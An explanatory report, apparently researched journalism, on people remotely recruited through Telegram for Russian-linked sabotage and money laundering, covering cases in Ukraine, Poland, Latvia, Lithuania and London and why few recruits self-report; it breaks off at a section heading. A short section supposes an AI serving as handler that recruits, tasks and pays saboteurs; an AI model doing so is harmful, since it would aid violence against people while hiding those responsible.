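# Remotely recruited operatives who turn themselves in after learning who directs them

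## Who these recruits are and what counts as turning oneself in

Remotely recruited operatives are people who set fires, film, make deliveries or move money for someone they have usually never met, following instructions sent through a messaging app. European governments blame Russian intelligence services for many such arson and spying cases since 2022 (Moscow denies it), and fraud gangs use much the same method to launder stolen money. Many recruits do not know whom they are working for. Some find out, and a few of those go to the police of their own accord. Nobody has published a count of how many do.

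The BBC's *Ukrainian teen saboteurs recruited on Telegram to attack their own country* describes a boy whose path was fairly ordinary up to its last step. Vlad (the BBC changed his name) was 17 and had posted in two Telegram channels that he wanted remote work. Within half an hour, a man calling himself Roman answered. Roman first sent him to collect a grenade and paid him $30 even though it wasn't there. Vlad then set fire to a conscription service van and filmed it, for which he got about $100 of a promised $1,500. Roman said he would get the rest after planting a bomb in another van. The people who run such channels don't present them as Russian, and they play on anger at the draft. Vlad expressed some of that anger himself, telling the BBC that nobody likes conscription officers. While connecting the wires, he thought the bomb might kill him, but he kept going. Ukraine's security service,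 the SBU, had been watching him and stopped the attack.

Vlad is younger than most. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a dataset of Russian-linked attacks in Europe. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 172 perpetrators in 151 incidents, of whom only 25 were 21 or younger. About 95 percent had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, 44 had a criminal record, and nearly all did it for money. Roughly nine in ten worked with at least one other person. *Russia's low-level agents*, a Leiden University study of 145 operatives, found that their employers reused them quite frequently. Officials often call such people disposable or single-use agents, hired for a job or two and then dropped, which is therefore only partly right.

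### How remote recruitment hides the sponsor

Roman was Vlad's handler, the person or system that gives out tasks and pays for them. A handler acts for a sponsor, the state, gang or other party that wants the work done. The methods used to hide the sponsor from the recruit are mostly simple and inexpensive.

Handlers can easily hide their names, even from recruits they have met. Members of a Polish sabotage network never learned who their commander "Andrii" was, according to NGL.media's *Puppets from the Telegram*. *The Bitcoin trail revealing how Russia pressured a teen to spy* (Saito, Koper and colleagues, 2025) follows the case of Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager whom Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) sent to Europe in 2024. Pavan had met his handler but knew him only as "Slon", Russian for elephant. Slon's fake online profile used a photograph of a Donetsk teacher without the teacher's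 knowledge.

Middlemen separate recruits from the people directing them. A German security source told reporters for *Make a Molotov Cocktail* (2024), an undercover investigation by the journalism network OCCRP, that low-level agents often cannot tell whether they work for organised crime or for a secret service. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, described one chain in which a man called Green gave out graffiti and arson jobs, a user nicknamed MOT vetted recruits and oversaw payments, and a Russian handler sat above them both. However, Leiden University notes that careless security by Russian officers sometimes exposes a direct link to the operative.

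*Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes three saboteurs who each received about $1,000 in the cryptocurrency Tether from a single broker's wallet. A blockchain analyst can trace all three payments to that wallet, but a recruit sees only that their own balance has increased.

Some handlers name a false sponsor, a practice known as a false flag. ICCT describes Telegram channels posing as British right-wing extremists that offered £2,500 for burning a police vehicle and £100 for a video of vandalism against a mosque. Others give no reason for the task. UNITED24 Media reports that a 15-year-old Ukrainian girl agreed to collect a package from a stranger and take it to a police station for up to $2,000, and said afterwards that she had not suspected that anyone from Russia was involved.

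### How much a recruit knows

*Money Mules*, from the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3), sorts money mules, people who move criminal money for someone else, into three groups by how much they know. Unwitting mules do not know they are part of a crime and may believe they are helping an employer or a romantic partner. Witting mules ignore warning signs and may keep opening accounts after bank staff have cautioned them. They generally started out unwitting. Complicit mules know what they are doing, and some recruit others.

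That scale measures knowledge of the crime. Sabotage needs a second scale for knowledge of the sponsor, because a man who throws a petrol bomb knows from the start that he is committing arson but may not learn of Russia's involvement until his trial. Discovery, the point at which a recruit learns or becomes convinced of the truth, can therefore mean learning that the work is criminal or, for someone like the arsonist who already knows that, learning who is behind it.

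It is hard to say how many recruits don't know who sponsors them. ICCT reports that the youngest perpetrators it studied were often unaware of the true client, while all but one of the 26 with a clear pro-Kremlin stance knew. The German federal police say such agents often do not know who orders the work or why, according to Espreso's *Berlin warns against “disposable agents” as Russia targets recruits online* (2025). Many arrested Ukrainians claim the same, according to the Irish Times' *How Russia recruits Ukrainians to attack their own country* (2025), but suspects have a strong reason to claim ignorance.

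### From first doubt to a police station

Between taking the job and reporting it, a recruit has to suspect something, become sure of it, decide to stop, decide to tell someone, and find somewhere to report it. Some recruits get no further at each step.

Some recruits become suspicious early but do nothing about it, like the money mules who ignore their bank's warnings. Others never find out what their handlers intend. New Lines Magazine describes two Ukrainian teenagers who took "easy money" to make and plant a bomb. They did not know that their handlers planned to kill them with it, and the handlers set it off while they were still carrying it. The older boy died on the spot.

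Recruits who quit can also lose money or face threats. Roman held back most of Vlad's pay until the next job, so quitting meant losing about $1,400. IC3 warns that criminals may threaten mules and their families with violence if they quit, and Pavan told prosecutors that the FSB men had said they would kill him if he did not comply.

A recruit can still quit silently by blocking the account, throwing away the phone and telling no one. The handler then loses a worker, but the police learn nothing. IC3 advises money mules to break off contact and stop the transfers, then keep receipts and messages, and then notify the police and the bank. A mule who only breaks off contact and stops the transfers has quit without turning themselves in. Stopping there is probably tempting, because IC3 also warns of federal charges that carry up to 30 years in prison.

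The last step may not be easy for someone abroad, and around half of the perpetrators ICCT studied did not live in the country they attacked. Pavan, who spoke no Polish, ended up asking the receptionist of his budget hotel in Warsaw to call the police.

### Four things that news reports mix

"Came forward", "confessed" and "cooperated" can each describe quite different conduct.

A person who refuses an offer and tells the authorities has reported an approach. In Germany, a campaign by the federal criminal police (BKA, 2025) and the intelligence services asks social media users to ignore recruitment attempts and report them. RUSI recommends rewards for such reports. They are useful, and they are easy to make because the person has nothing to confess. But they provide almost no evidence of what someone who has already taken the money will do.

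A recruit self-reports by telling the police, a security service or a bank about a task they have accepted or done, before any of these contacts them. If the recruit reports before doing the task, the police can still prevent the harm and the recruit has less to answer for. A recruit who reports afterwards is handing over evidence of a completed crime.

Pavan did turn himself in. FSB officers recruited him in occupied Donetsk after his arrest there in late April 2024. They gave him $2,000 in cash, and Slon later sent him bitcoin worth more than $500. He had set up the fake Instagram account they wanted and chatted up an American defence contractor in Copenhagen, but the court files give no sign that he ever passed on anything sensitive. He therefore belongs with the recruits who report after doing minor tasks but before the main one. On 22 May, after drinking and becoming suddenly afraid,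 he confessed to the police. He still got 20 months. Prosecutors said this was below the usual five-year minimum because of his age and because he had admitted guilt and cooperated, reasons that could also apply to someone caught in the act. Reuters' *Canadian teen jailed in Poland as Russia spy may be freed early* (2025) reports that a Polish court later said he could leave prison early under certain conditions. He had known for weeks that he was working for the FSB, so discovering this does not explain why he confessed when he did.

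The fourth kind is confession after arrest, as in Vlad's case. Such confessions can be valuable. In the case of the girl with the package, Ukrainian police had already arrested another recruit, who then let counterintelligence officers read his exchanges with his handlers, and agents swapped out his bomb materials. But his cooperation doesn't show whether he would have turned himself in voluntarily.

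When recruits work in a group and the police arrest one of them, another may turn themselves in before being arrested too. This meets the definition of a self-report, but the arrest did more to cause it than any discovery about the sponsor, so a careful count should record such cases separately.

### The self-report rate and its missing denominator

The self-report rate is the number of self-reports divided by the number of recruits who reached discovery, and it depends heavily on that denominator. Suppose, as an invented example, that a handler messages 1,000 people. Nine hundred refuse or ignore the offer, and 20 of them tell the police. The other 100 accept. Forty of those eventually learn what they are part of, and four of the 40 go to the police unprompted. The self-report rate is 4 in 40, or 10%. Dividing by all 100 who accepted would give 4%.

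| Denominator | People | Four self-reports as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone approached | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Everyone recruited | 100 | 4% |
| Everyone who reached discovery | 40 | 10% |

These figures are all correct. A security service estimating how likely a recruit is to give a plot away needs the 4 percent figure. The 10 percent figure bears on whether learning the truth prompts people to turn themselves in. The 0.4 percent figure is close to useless because it is unclear who counts as "approached". OCCRP found that one recruiting account had advertised at least eight times in a year on a Telegram channel with 550,000 subscribers. Adding the 20 reports of approaches to the four self-reports multiplies the numerator by six.

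In real life nobody sees all forty. Say the police catch one in three of the 36 who knew and kept quiet, which makes 12. Their files now hold 16 people who reached discovery, four of whom came in by themselves, and the rate looks like 25 percent. In general, if *p* is the true rate and *c* is the chance that the police catch a recruit who knew and stayed silent, the files show

*p* / (*p* + *c*(1 − *p*)),

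which is too high whenever *c* is below 1. Every self-reporter is in the files by definition. The silent ones get there only by being caught.

For Russian sabotage, *c* may well be low. ICCT notes that German authorities recorded 320 suspected attempts in 2025 and rarely identified the perpetrators. ICCT counts only incidents it can confidently attribute to Russia, and 29 of the 41 it added in its latest update were older cases that had come to light late. Riehle (2026), writing in the Moscow Times, objects to the word "disposable" partly because it draws attention away from still-unidentified agents who are moving on to more complex tasks.

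The public record can also understate how often recruits turn themselves in. A recruit who comes forward before doing any harm may never appear in court, and a security service that learns something from him has good reason to keep quiet about it. In an answer the Bundestag printed in 2026, the German government withheld information about "disposable agents" on the ground that even classified disclosure to parliament would be too risky. If all 12 arrests in the invented example became public but only one of the four self-reports did, a newspaper reader would count one self-report in 13 cases, or about 8 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent.

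Even the best-known total may not include many people who turned themselves in. The BBC reports that the SBU identified more than 800 Ukrainians as Russian recruits over two years, 240 of them minors, while the Irish Times reports that the SBU arrested more than 800. The total may include people who turned themselves in if the BBC's wording is right, but there may be hardly any if the Irish Times's is, and then dividing by 800 to estimate the share who did so would mean little.

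### Why it matters when the handler is an AI

The recruiting account that OCCRP's reporters wrote to was named "Privet Bot", but it was mostly not automated. The reporters selected a language and a country from preset menus, and then a live person appeared to take over. An AI system could also handle that later conversation.

Counterintelligence services have traditionally learned about enemy agents from defecting officers, who know the names of the agents they run. Middlemen like Green know names too. If an AI recruits, tasks and pays the agents, the sponsoring service may have no officer who has read the chats and could defect and name the recruits. Investigators would still have wallets, phones and perhaps server logs. Whoever set up the system might talk, but may know few of the people it hired. The recruits would be among the few other human sources, and each would have only a chat history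 to go on. Pavan's handler already wrote to him at times in stilted English, as if through a translation app.

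## Telegram saboteurs in Poland and Latvia

In March 2023 Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) began arresting people who had put up leaflets and hidden cameras for a man on Telegram calling himself Andrii. Sixteen of them appeared before a court in Lublin. Nothing in the reporting on the case suggests that any of them went to the police before being arrested, although several had good reason by then to know whom they were helping.

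### From leaflets to railway lines

The group grew out of job adverts. NGL.media traced one member, Maksym L., to a Telegram post of February 2022 that offered money for drawing hashtags. He was 22, had just moved from the Ukrainian city of Poltava to Warsaw, and wanted more work. The Washington Post investigation *Russia recruited operatives online to target weapons crossing Poland* (Miller, Morris and Ilyushina) dates the adverts to early 2023, when they appeared among job offers, housing tips and scams in channels for refugees. The charges cover January 2023 onwards. If NGL.media is right, Maksym had about a year longer than the charges suggest to work out what he had joined.

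According to *Ukrainian and Belarusian sentenced in Russian spy case*, a report by the Polish state news agency PAP, prosecutors wrote that members got $5 for posting a leaflet and $300 to $400 for installing a camera, and were offered $10,000 for derailing a train. Polish officials told Miller and colleagues that the first jobs, posting leaflets with slogans such as "NATO GO HOME", were partly a test. Recruits who sent photographs of the finished job had shown they would work against their host country, and they got more dangerous assignments. Members installed the cameras along railway lines and near the airport at Rzeszów, through which much of the West's military aid reaches Ukraine.

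Nobody has publicly identified Andrii, who also went by Andrzej and Gabriel K. He assigned tasks, paid for them and introduced members to one another. The Polish authorities, who had messages intercepted by the ABW, Poland's internal security agency, seem to have changed their minds about who employed him. Officials told the Washington Post in 2023 that it was the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, but the prosecutors named the Fifth Service of the FSB. A recruit who had only the chat messages could hardly have worked out more than that Andrii probably worked for Russia.

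### What the members knew

Artur M., a teenager from Chernihiv, met another Ukrainian teenager, Rostyslav K., in a Telegram dating chat. Rostyslav, who used the name Barbados, offered him work painting graffiti and handing out leaflets, and then $20 for every new person he brought in. NGL.media reports that Artur found about fifty candidates and later testified that he hadn't known what they would have to do. After the recruiting, he got $200 to buy video cameras. Andrii gave him the cover story that they were to protect a new shop in Warsaw.

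Artur gave the cameras to a stranger in a black hoodie, who turned out to be Maksym L., and they later travelled to Rzeszów and installed one near the airport. Artur had been told the cameras were for a Warsaw shop, so from that day, at the latest, he could have known that the story was false. He had another chance in March 2023, when Rostyslav phoned and told him to delete all his Telegram messages immediately. Artur deleted them, and ABW officers came to his flat the same evening.

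Police had already picked up Rostyslav in June 2022, when they found him in a sports club late at night. They took him to a juvenile centre, where staff noticed his cash and three phones. He told them he dealt in cryptocurrency. He apparently said nothing about Andrii, and he was still passing on tasks the following winter.

The case of Yaroslav B., 44, is harder to explain. He was a political scientist who had fought for Ukraine in the Donbas for a year and a half, and his mother told NGL.media that he had always been against Russia. A friend put him in touch with Andrii, and he wrote that he wouldn't mind earning some money. His first job was seven pieces of anti-war graffiti at $50 each, which would not have looked like work for Russia. But The Insider's *Spies working for Russia disappear in Poland following release from custody* (2024) reports that prosecutors also accused him of lending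 a bank account for the group's payments and registering SIM cards for the railway cameras. Registering SIM cards for a stranger's cameras should have worried him much more than the graffiti.

The best evidence that a member knew about Russia concerns Maria M., a 20-year-old Belarusian student. Her father told the Washington Post that when he asked how she and her boyfriend were paying for their trips around Poland, she said the boyfriend had cryptocurrency "received from Russia for some actions" and wasn't telling her what he did. The ABW says that she knew the true nature of the work and "did not find it disturbing". Her father says she did nothing wrong, but even by his account she knew about the Russian money, and neither of them seems to have told anyone. Police arrested the couple on a trip to the Baltic coast. Polish officials say the two were there to watch the port of Gdynia as a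 large arms shipment came in. The boyfriend is almost certainly the Uladzislau P. whom the Lublin court sentenced to two years and ten months in September 2024.

No record shows what Maksym L. believed. His girlfriend told prosecutors that he often brought home cameras and SIM cards, which she had assumed he was selling. He recruited friends and passed on payments together with Artem A., who was 19 when they met. The court sentenced each of them to six years.

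Several of those convicted were educated enough to notice who was directing them. The Moscow Times' *Poland Finds 14 Foreigners Guilty of Spying for Russia* (2023) lists two lawyers, a French teacher, a pharmacy technician and a software engineer, along with a Russian ice hockey player. Money seems to explain their conduct better than ignorance does. Euromaidan Press' *Polish court convicts 14 Ukrainians, Belarusians, Russians of spying for Russia* reports that the judge found they had all acted for financial gain. Artur earned about 19,000 zloty and Maksym over 20,000, roughly $5,000, according to Notes from Poland (2023).

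Officials told Miller and colleagues that even junior members began to realise they were probably working for Moscow as the tasks grew more serious. Some told themselves that the work was fairly harmless or that they needed the money, and some may have thought it was too late to back out. Officials have an interest in saying that defendants knew, but what Maria told her father and where Artur put his camera are consistent with their account.

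### How the police found them

A passer-by saw a camera lens in the bushes beside a railway line and reported it. Investigators combined data from the camera with phone records and soon identified a suspect, who told them about other members of the group, including his handler. The ABW wanted to keep watching the group, but it intercepted messages about derailing a train and had to act.

Police made the arrests between 3 March and 1 August 2023, and the government announced the first of them on 16 March. From then on, anyone still free who had put up leaflets or cameras for Andrii could learn from the news what the work had been for. UNN's *Spying in favor of Russia* reports that, according to the prosecutors, at least a dozen people besides the defendants had taken orders from him. No public account mentions any of them coming forward. The prosecutors say the group was active until June,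 three months after the announcement, and police arrested the hockey player that month after he had surveilled border crossings.

*Indictment in spy network case* (2023), from Poland's Special Services Coordinator, states that all sixteen defendants had "voluntarily surrendered to the punishment", meaning that they had agreed to a plea deal, in which defendants accept a sentence without a full trial. The phrase could be misread as saying that they turned themselves in, but all sixteen were in custody at the time. Two later withdrew from the deal.

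The count of self-reports in Lublin is therefore zero out of sixteen, which is only weak evidence of how often recruits turn themselves in. If one recruit in ten did so, each deciding independently, a group of sixteen would still contain no self-reporter about 19 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 16). The count also covers only people the state prosecuted, so it omits anyone who became a witness instead.

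Several members didn't stay to serve their sentences. Artur, Yaroslav and Maria all got short terms, left custody and vanished.

### The Latvian chain

Latvian investigators got their case from a piece of paper that a young man dropped in May 2022 on a driveway in Rembate, a village a few kilometres from the Lielvārde military airfield. According to *From Kyiv to Riga* (Springe and Roonemaa, 2024), the woman who lived there forgot about it until the next day, when she read the heading, which mentioned a mission and the airfield, and gave it to her son-in-law, who worked in the armed forces. The paper also listed expenses, one of which led investigators to a camera rental company that had kept a copy of the customer's identity card.

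Sergejs Hodonovičs, 21, was looking for marijuana on Telegram when he met Green, a middleman whose real name is Gļeb. In April 2022 Green sent him to Tallinn with another recruit to paint "Killnet hacked you" along the wall of a complex that houses NATO's cyber defence centre. Killnet is a Russian-speaking hacker group. Hodonovičs got 400 euros for this and another 400 for photographing an airfield.

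He knew early on that the people around Green were criminals, since he had once carried a bag of cash from a Tallinn hotel to Riga for Green's money-laundering business. His ignorance is hard to believe in the case of the airfield, because he had prepared an innocent explanation in case anybody asked about the pictures. When an interrogator suggested that he must have realised this was a military site, he said, "Well, yes", and added that the client had promised not to send the photographs to anyone.

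The payments for those photographs led to Martins Griķis, 20, known on Telegram as MOT. Hodonovičs had received 630 euros from the account of a man named Timurs, who testified that he had lent his bank card to Griķis, a former classmate. Several other classmates had lent theirs. Griķis had started by changing cryptocurrency into euros for a client called Alexander, earning about 10,000 euros in commission over two years. He went on to find recruits and check whether they were reliable.

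Alexander, who was usually drunk when he phoned, told Griķis that he was really Vadim, a 25-year-old chef from Dnipro in Ukraine who had worked in a fraudulent call centre. That would make him an ordinary criminal with no link to Russian intelligence. But Alexander was also ordering arson in Kyiv a month before the invasion, and Griķis told investigators that another recruit had gone to Ukraine to paint the letter Z, the Russian army's symbol. By then Griķis had about as much evidence of a Russian sponsor as anyone below Alexander in the chain could get.

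Ivans Tarabanovs, whom Hodonovičs called the Kid, was the man sent to Kyiv. He was supposed to set a military building on fire in January 2022, but he lost his nerve, burned only an outside wall and took a bus to Poland. Three months later he painted the wall in Tallinn and boasted to Hodonovičs that it wasn't his first job. He testified that he hadn't known of any tie between Alexander and Russian intelligence, and had thought Alexander was a gangster who would make trouble if the work didn't get done. Latvian investigators identified him in the same case. His trial was still under way in July 2024, with a verdict due that autumn.

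Griķis and Hodonovičs admitted spying for Russia, and on appeal the court sentenced them to three years and to two years and eight months, respectively. The prosecutor, Salvis Skaistais, took the confessions to mean that they had known whom they were working for. But the confessions are weak evidence of what either man believed in the weeks when he could still have gone to the police, because both confessed after their arrest, when investigators had every reason to tell them who Alexander was. The case files contain no document tying Alexander to the GRU, and the link rests on information from the Latvian security services.

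Griķis also told investigators about recruits who quit. He would often find someone, buy the tickets and pay an advance, and then the person would disappear. One man who had agreed to set a building on fire got scared and backed out. Normunds Mežviets, head of Latvia's State Security Service, told Springe and Roonemaa that graffiti and photographs don't seem that dangerous to people at first, while even those with criminal records hesitate to burn a house that may have someone inside. Some of the people who disappeared had probably just wanted the advance. Others, like the man who backed out, had learned enough to want no part in it. Any of them could have exposed the network to Latvian authorities before the airfield job, but none is reported to have done so, and the case began with a gardener instead.

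### Two recruits who went to the authorities

Reporters have described two recruits in the region who turned themselves in after 2022. One is Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager who confessed to the Warsaw police after his minor tasks but before the main one.

The other is a Ukrainian refugee in Vilnius whom Yaffa's New Yorker article *Inside Russia’s Secret Campaign of Sabotage in Europe* calls Anna. In April 2024 an old acquaintance from Kharkiv phoned to ask her to pick up a package for a friend. She collected a bag from a locker at the railway station. A Telegram user called Warrior2Alpha then asked her to photograph the contents, an odd mixture of electronics and household goods, and to put the bag in another locker. By then she had looked at his profile, which showed a pistol, something like a missile and a Russian flag.

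Anna had no proof, but she worried that she was helping the Russian war effort. She told her sister, whose friend worked in law enforcement in Ukraine. He promised to alert the Lithuanian authorities and advised her to delete the photograph. Within days, counterterrorism police came to her door and found detonators in the bag.

They replaced the contents and asked her to carry on as if nothing had happened. Daniil Bardadim, a 17-year-old Ukrainian, collected the bag. He had recently set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius and was on his way to Riga to start another fire. Tomasz Siemoniak, the minister in charge of Poland's special services, told Yaffa that Bardadim's arrest prompted the investigation that linked the fire at Warsaw's huge Marywilska shopping centre to Russia. Yaffa reports no charge against Anna.

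Anna's is the closest documented case to a recruit who finds out who is directing them and then reports it. She had done two small tasks and refused nothing, so she meets the definition of a self-report. She differs from the Lublin recruits in ways that probably matter. Yaffa describes the tasks as a favour and mentions no payment. Anna had fled the war she now feared she was contributing to, and she had someone to ask who was neither a stranger nor a Lithuanian policeman.

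Several people around Bardadim guessed what was going on and kept quiet. He told investigators that he began to suspect what his handler wanted before the IKEA fire, and that he bought only half the fuel he was told to buy because he "wanted the damage to be smaller". Tarabanovs had taken a similar half-measure in Kyiv. Bardadim's friend Oleksandr, who was with him in Vilnius, worked out what he was doing and said nothing. When Bardadim left on his next trip, Oleksandr knew he was going to set something on fire and stayed behind in Warsaw, where police later arrested him. Bardadim also said he considered refusing the second job but feared the anger of Serhiy Chaliy, the older man who had recruited him. A court sentenced Bardadim to three years.

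Loyalty, like fear, can keep a recruit from refusing a job. In the summer of 2024, recruits carried parcels across the Baltic states, and the parcels later caught fire at courier depots in Germany, Poland and England. One of the carriers was Vasily Kovacs, a 62-year-old living in Latvia. Weiss and Kopaleishvili (2025) report in *Revealed* that he wondered why anyone needed a string of couriers for something the post could deliver, but felt he couldn't refuse the man who had asked him, his son's godfather. Latvian officers arrested him in March 2025, more than seven months after the fires. Lithuanian prosecutors have charged him with belonging to a terrorist group. He denies it, and a relative says he thought he was carrying massage pillows.

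The godfather, Andrei Baburov, confessed to journalists by telephone from St Petersburg, where a Lithuanian warrant can't reach him. He said he felt guilty and hadn't wanted to get anyone in trouble, but he did not turn himself in to the police.

Two cases is a minimum, since Lithuanian, Latvian and Estonian court files and local papers may well hold others. But when it is known what led to an arrest, it was usually something other than a recruit's conscience. After the attempt to burn Latvia's Museum of the Occupation in February 2024, police identified the attacker from DNA on the mask and gloves he had left behind. In Frankfurt that June, the intended victim of an alleged murder plot alerted the police.

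### Why a quiet report might never come out

Anna's part in the IKEA case became public because a journalist told her story under a pseudonym. The court had heard the evidence against Bardadim in secret. Polish officials also classified the court records in the Lublin case, and much of what the public knows about it comes from files that reporters managed to see.

In a report on its work in 2024 and 2025, ABW says it could publish only some of its counterintelligence results, mainly those that had come out in court. It used most of the others in different ways, such as to ban people from entering Poland or to expel them. Polish law also guarantees that the agency will never reveal the identity of people who cooperate with it. That guarantee would cover recruits who turn themselves in, and a rule exempting people who come forward in time could also spare them a trial.

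The newest reporting channel is a Telegram chatbot that the ABW opened in 2025. Notes from Poland describes it as a quick and anonymous way to report sabotage or attempted recruitment. It works in Polish, English, Ukrainian and Russian. Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, promises confidentiality in *Sabotage stoppen*, a leaflet for people who have received recruitment offers. A recruit who has already taken money could use either channel, but if the report is anonymous, the agency may not be able to tell whether it came from such a recruit or someone else.

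Newspapers have reported no recruits turning themselves in, but the files may contain a few cases. There are probably not a great many, because a steady flow of self-reports would have produced more stings like the one in Vilnius, and stings end in arrests that become public.

### The scale, and the move away from single-use agents

Self-reports would be most useful in Poland. Notes from Poland (2026) reports that 31 of the 151 incidents in ICCT's count took place there, more than anywhere else. The Associated Press's own tally of incidents that Western officials link to Moscow also has just over 150.

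The ABW opened 6 espionage investigations in 2022, 13 in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. The 69 from the last two years equal the total for 1991 to 2023. Since the full-scale invasion, the agency has named 91 suspects. Prosecutors have charged 82 of them with espionage, and 62 of those have been in custody at some point, a number sometimes mistaken for a two-year figure. These totals include classic spying and cases involving Belarus, so they don't show how many people were recruited through Telegram. A Polish security officer told Yaffa that only two of the 62 people arrested seemed to have acted mainly out of sympathy for Russia.

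Russian services are also changing whom they recruit. ABW's *Komunikat dotyczący działalności dywersyjnej FR*, a public notice on Russian sabotage, describes a turn in 2024 towards arson against civilian targets such as warehouses and large shops. According to the agency's May 2026 report, Russian services still relied mainly on one-off agents found online in 2023, but have since put more effort into "complex subversive cells" built on organised crime. They prefer former soldiers, policemen and Wagner mercenaries, and they train people in Russia, most of them foreigners, to use weapons and explosives. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026), an Associated Press report, discusses this shift alongside the November 2025 explosion on a Polish railway line. The two Ukrainians whom investigators blame for that attack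 entered from Belarus and escaped the same way, and their travel was better planned than anything Artur M. was offered.

The break may not be so clean. The ABW had told the Washington Post that the Lublin group worked in cells, each with a leader whom Russian intelligence trusted. In *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, Schuurman (2026) found that more than a third of the agents in the Leiden dataset had taken part in several operations, and over a quarter had worked in several countries. Riehle argues that Russian services have always hoped such people would progress, and have handled them accordingly. On that view, the Lublin group was being promoted as it moved from leaflets to trains, and the cells of 2025 are the result of such promotion. Cheap commissions have also continued. In July 2026 Polish prosecutors indicted a Belarusian, Vitalij S., for allegedly preparing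 to burn down a warehouse near Lublin on the orders of a foreign intelligence service, according to ABW's *Obywatel Białorusi oskarżony o planowanie aktu dywersji na zlecenie obcego wywiadu* (2026).

If the ABW is right about how recruitment is changing, fewer recruits will start work without knowing who directs them. A former Wagner fighter who has trained with explosives in Russia knows who his sponsor is before he gets his first task. A car thief hired through his gang may not know, but he is used to not asking, and he has more to hide from the police than a student with leaflets. People who answer adverts for odd jobs are the most likely to be shocked by the truth, and they may be a shrinking share of recruits in Poland.

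## The London warehouse arson: recruits who knew and stayed silent

On the night of 20 March 2024, two men from south London climbed over a wall in Leyton, east London, poured petrol along the front of two warehouse units and lit it. The firms inside shipped goods to Ukraine, including equipment for Starlink satellite internet. The two men did it for money and didn't know the order came from the Wagner Group, a mercenary company the Russian state had taken over the year before. One of them found out within a month. The man who had hired him also found out, and a drug dealer in Wales had known before the fire. No published account of the case describes any of the three going to the police.

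### How the job got from Wagner to Leyton

The most complete record of the case is the judge's sentencing remarks, the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025). Dylan Earl, 20, dealt drugs and lived with his parents in Leicestershire. In June 2023 he joined a Telegram channel for Wagner supporters. On 16 March 2024 he got his first task from Privet Bot, the recruiting account that OCCRP's reporters also wrote to. The BBC's *Why small-time criminals burned a London warehouse for Russia's mercenary group Wagner* quotes the message, which described the warehouse owners as people who aided "Ukrainian terrorists".

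Earl found Jake Reeves, a 22-year-old cleaner at Gatwick Airport, in a Telegram group that connected criminals. Reeves brought in Nii Mensah, whom he knew from college, and Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. Paul English, 61, drove the car. He told police that Asmena had paid him £500.

Privet Bot then complained that Earl had gone ahead without approval, and refused to pay. Earl later told a psychiatrist that he had received 5,000 euros in cryptocurrency, but the men below him seem to have been paid nothing. Reeves was expecting £8,000, and Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000. They chased Earl for the money for weeks. A cheated recruit has a motive to report his employer, but these men could hardly have done so without admitting to the fire.

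### When each man learned about Wagner

The table combines the sentencing remarks with the verdicts and sentences published by the Crown Prosecution Service, or CPS.

| Person | Part in the case | Learned of the Russian link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earl | Organiser | Knew from the start | Pleaded guilty; 17 years in custody |
| Reeves | Recruited Mensah | After the fire, by early April | Pleaded guilty; 12 years |
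| Mensah | Filmed the fire | After the fire, before his arrest on 19 April | Guilty of aggravated arson; 9 years |
| Rose | Lit the fire | After the fire, date unknown | Guilty of aggravated arson; 8 years, plus 10 months for a knife |
| Asmena | Waited in the car | After the fire, date unknown | Guilty of aggravated arson; 7 years |
| English | Driver | No sign that he knew | Cleared |
| Ashton Evans | Bought drugs from Earl, discussed the next attack | Before the fire, by mid-March | Guilty on one of two counts of failing to disclose; 9 years, including 3 for drugs |
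| Dmitrijus Paulauskas | Friend of Reeves | Heard of the plots, said he didn't believe them | Cleared on both counts of failing to disclose |

Of these recruits, Reeves is the most useful for studying discovery, because he took the job without knowing whom it was for. He told a probation officer that someone online had described the target as a "bad person". After the fire he was still asking Earl why Wagner had wanted the place burned, and Earl answered that a Ukrainian ran it and sent lorries to Ukraine. By then Earl had a second task, which was to attack a wine shop and a restaurant in Mayfair belonging to Evgeny Chichvarkin, an exiled critic of Vladimir Putin, and to kidnap Chichvarkin. Reeves boasted to a close friend that he had a contact with Wagner jobs that could get people prosecuted for terrorism. He also sent Mensah a video of an explosive device and asked who might set one off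 in Mayfair for £20,000 to £30,000.

Reeves said he was stringing Earl along to get his money. The judge accepted that Reeves may have hoped to, but pointed out that he had recruited Mensah a second time. Mensah was also prepared to consider more work once he knew what lay behind the first job.

It is less clear what Rose and Asmena knew. Prosecutors accepted that neither man knew the purpose of the fire until afterwards, but police didn't arrest them until 1 August, and by then they could have learned it from Mensah or from news of the earlier arrests. They may also have first learned it from the police.

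Evans, 19, first messaged Earl to buy cocaine. On 12 March Earl sent him the name of Grey Zone, a Telegram channel that published on Wagner's behalf, and three days before the fire he sent part of the warehouse's postcode. Evans asked on 23 March whether "it" had been lit up, and offered to arrange reconnaissance for the next job. A week later he agreed to attack the wine shop for £25,000. When Earl mentioned that it was near Buckingham Palace, Evans replied that this would attract MI5, Britain's domestic security service. There is no evidence that he carried out the reconnaissance or the attack.

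As far as the public record shows, police found the ring without help from any of the recruits. According to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Group convicted after Russian-ordered arson attack in London*, local officers handled the case until they learned of a fire at the same company's warehouse in Madrid. Counter-terrorism detectives then took over and arrested Earl in a DIY shop's car park on 10 April. His phone held 5,702 instant messages.

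### The offence of failing to disclose

Under section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000, people must tell the police as soon as reasonably practicable if they have information that they know or believe might materially help to prevent someone else's act of terrorism, or to catch or convict the person responsible. Failing to do so is a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, but a defendant can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse.

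The duty also applies to people who neither joined a plot nor took money for it. A friend who hears a boast and believes it has the same duty as a recruit who has a target's address.

The information must concern terrorism, which in British law includes serious damage to property if the aim is to intimidate part of the public and advance a political cause. A man who thinks he burned a warehouse over a drug debt has no such information, so he has no duty to report under this section. For a recruit like Reeves, the duty therefore begins at about the time he learns what the fire was for, when he already has a serious crime of his own to hide.

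### What the jury had to decide

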